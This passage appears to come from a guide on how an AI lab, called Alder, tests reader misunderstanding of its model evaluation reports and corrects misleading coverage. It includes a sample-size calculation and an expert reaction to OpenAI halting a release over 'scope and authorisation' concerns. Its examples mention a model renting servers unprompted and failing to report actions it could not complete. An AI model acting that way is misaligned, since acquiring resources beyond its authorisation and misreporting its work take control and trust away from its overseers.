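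Alder would then ask everyone the same questions, such as whether the model had rented a server without anyone telling it to. It should count false beliefs and not only measure worry, because an accurate paragraph may rightly worry people. Some questions should also check for false reassurance, such as whether the tests proved that the model would never rent a server on its own. Otherwise Alder might choose a draft that corrects one false belief but creates another.

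The number of readers depends on how small a difference Alder wants to detect. Suppose 30 per cent of people hold a false belief after reading one draft and 40 per cent after reading the other. Alder wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference (the test's power) and accepts a 5 per cent chance of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level). The number needed for each draft is

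n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60)]² / 0.10² ≈ 356

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The 0.35 is the average of the two percentages, and the 0.10 is the difference between them. The square roots measure how much the answers would vary by chance. Because the formula squares the difference, halving it roughly quadruples the number of readers needed. To tell 30 per cent from 35, Alder would need nearly 1,400 readers for each draft.

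Two drafts therefore need 712 usable answers. Boehmert and colleagues discarded about a quarter of the 2,276 questionnaires they collected, mostly because people had rushed, ticked the same answer all the way down a page or got the day of the week wrong. At that rate, Alder would need to recruit about 950 people.

Alder could give another 356 people a version of its list that doesn't mention resource acquisition, to show how naming the category by itself affects readers. Another group could read only a headline that a journalist had written from the paragraph, since many people will see nothing else. Alder can run the study on the previous model's card to avoid leaking an unreleased model's results.

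The statistics behind this design are standard, but choosing the questions and deciding that a 10-point difference is worth detecting require judgement. Survey respondents read more attentively than people scrolling through the news, so the study will probably underestimate how often readers miss a condition.

### Correcting what spreads

Some misreadings will survive all this, and helping journalists before they write is easier than correcting their stories afterwards. In Britain the Science Media Centre, a press office for science, collects comments from researchers when a story breaks. It published *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* on 29 September 2026, after OpenAI stopped the release of a new model over safety concerns.

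One of those concerns was whether the model stayed within its "scope and authorisation". Fazl Barez of Oxford University noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what the phrase meant, and suggested that a model should pursue its assigned goals without treating them as permission to do anything that might help. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's explained that accurate reporting includes telling the user about actions the model could not complete. Baronchelli also cautioned that the information released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

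These comments gave reporters definitions and a warning about what nobody knew, but the experts had to guess what OpenAI meant. The comments also mixed explanation with opinion. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield University called for government-led regulation, and Baronchelli compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. That comparison makes a better headline than the warning about missing information. There is no evidence on whether the comments improved the coverage.

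A lab can reduce guesswork by defining its terms in the announcement and giving independent experts the full results a day or two early, if they agree not to comment before the release. It should state the most important limitation in the first paragraphs of its press release, rather than behind a link as IARC did.

Research on corrections supports replacing a circulating false story with a true one. In a 1994 experiment by the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read that a warehouse fire had started near a closet containing paint and gas cylinders, and later read that the closet had been empty. Many still blamed the paint when explaining the fire. They blamed the paint less often if the correction also gave another cause, such as arson.

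Suppose a website reports that Alder's AI has been secretly renting servers. "Our AI is not secretly renting servers" leaves readers wondering where the story came from. A better correction begins with the source of the confusion:

> In one test, our engineers told the model to rent a server, and it succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts. In 500 runs of a second test, where nobody asked it to, it never rented one. The report confused the two tests.

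Alder needn't fear that a correction will strengthen the false belief. The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for that effect in 2019 with more than 10,000 people and 52 political issues, and did not find it. But a correction can introduce the rumour to people who had never heard it, so Alder will have to judge when a claim has spread widely enough to need a public statement. If only a few hundred people have seen the claim, Alder could reply to them directly, and save a public statement for a claim that has reached the news.

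Alder should also ask any outlet that got the story wrong to change its headline, because later articles and search results will repeat it. If a later model succeeds at a test that an earlier one failed, Alder should add a dated note to the earlier model's card, or people will go on citing the old null result as evidence about AI in general.
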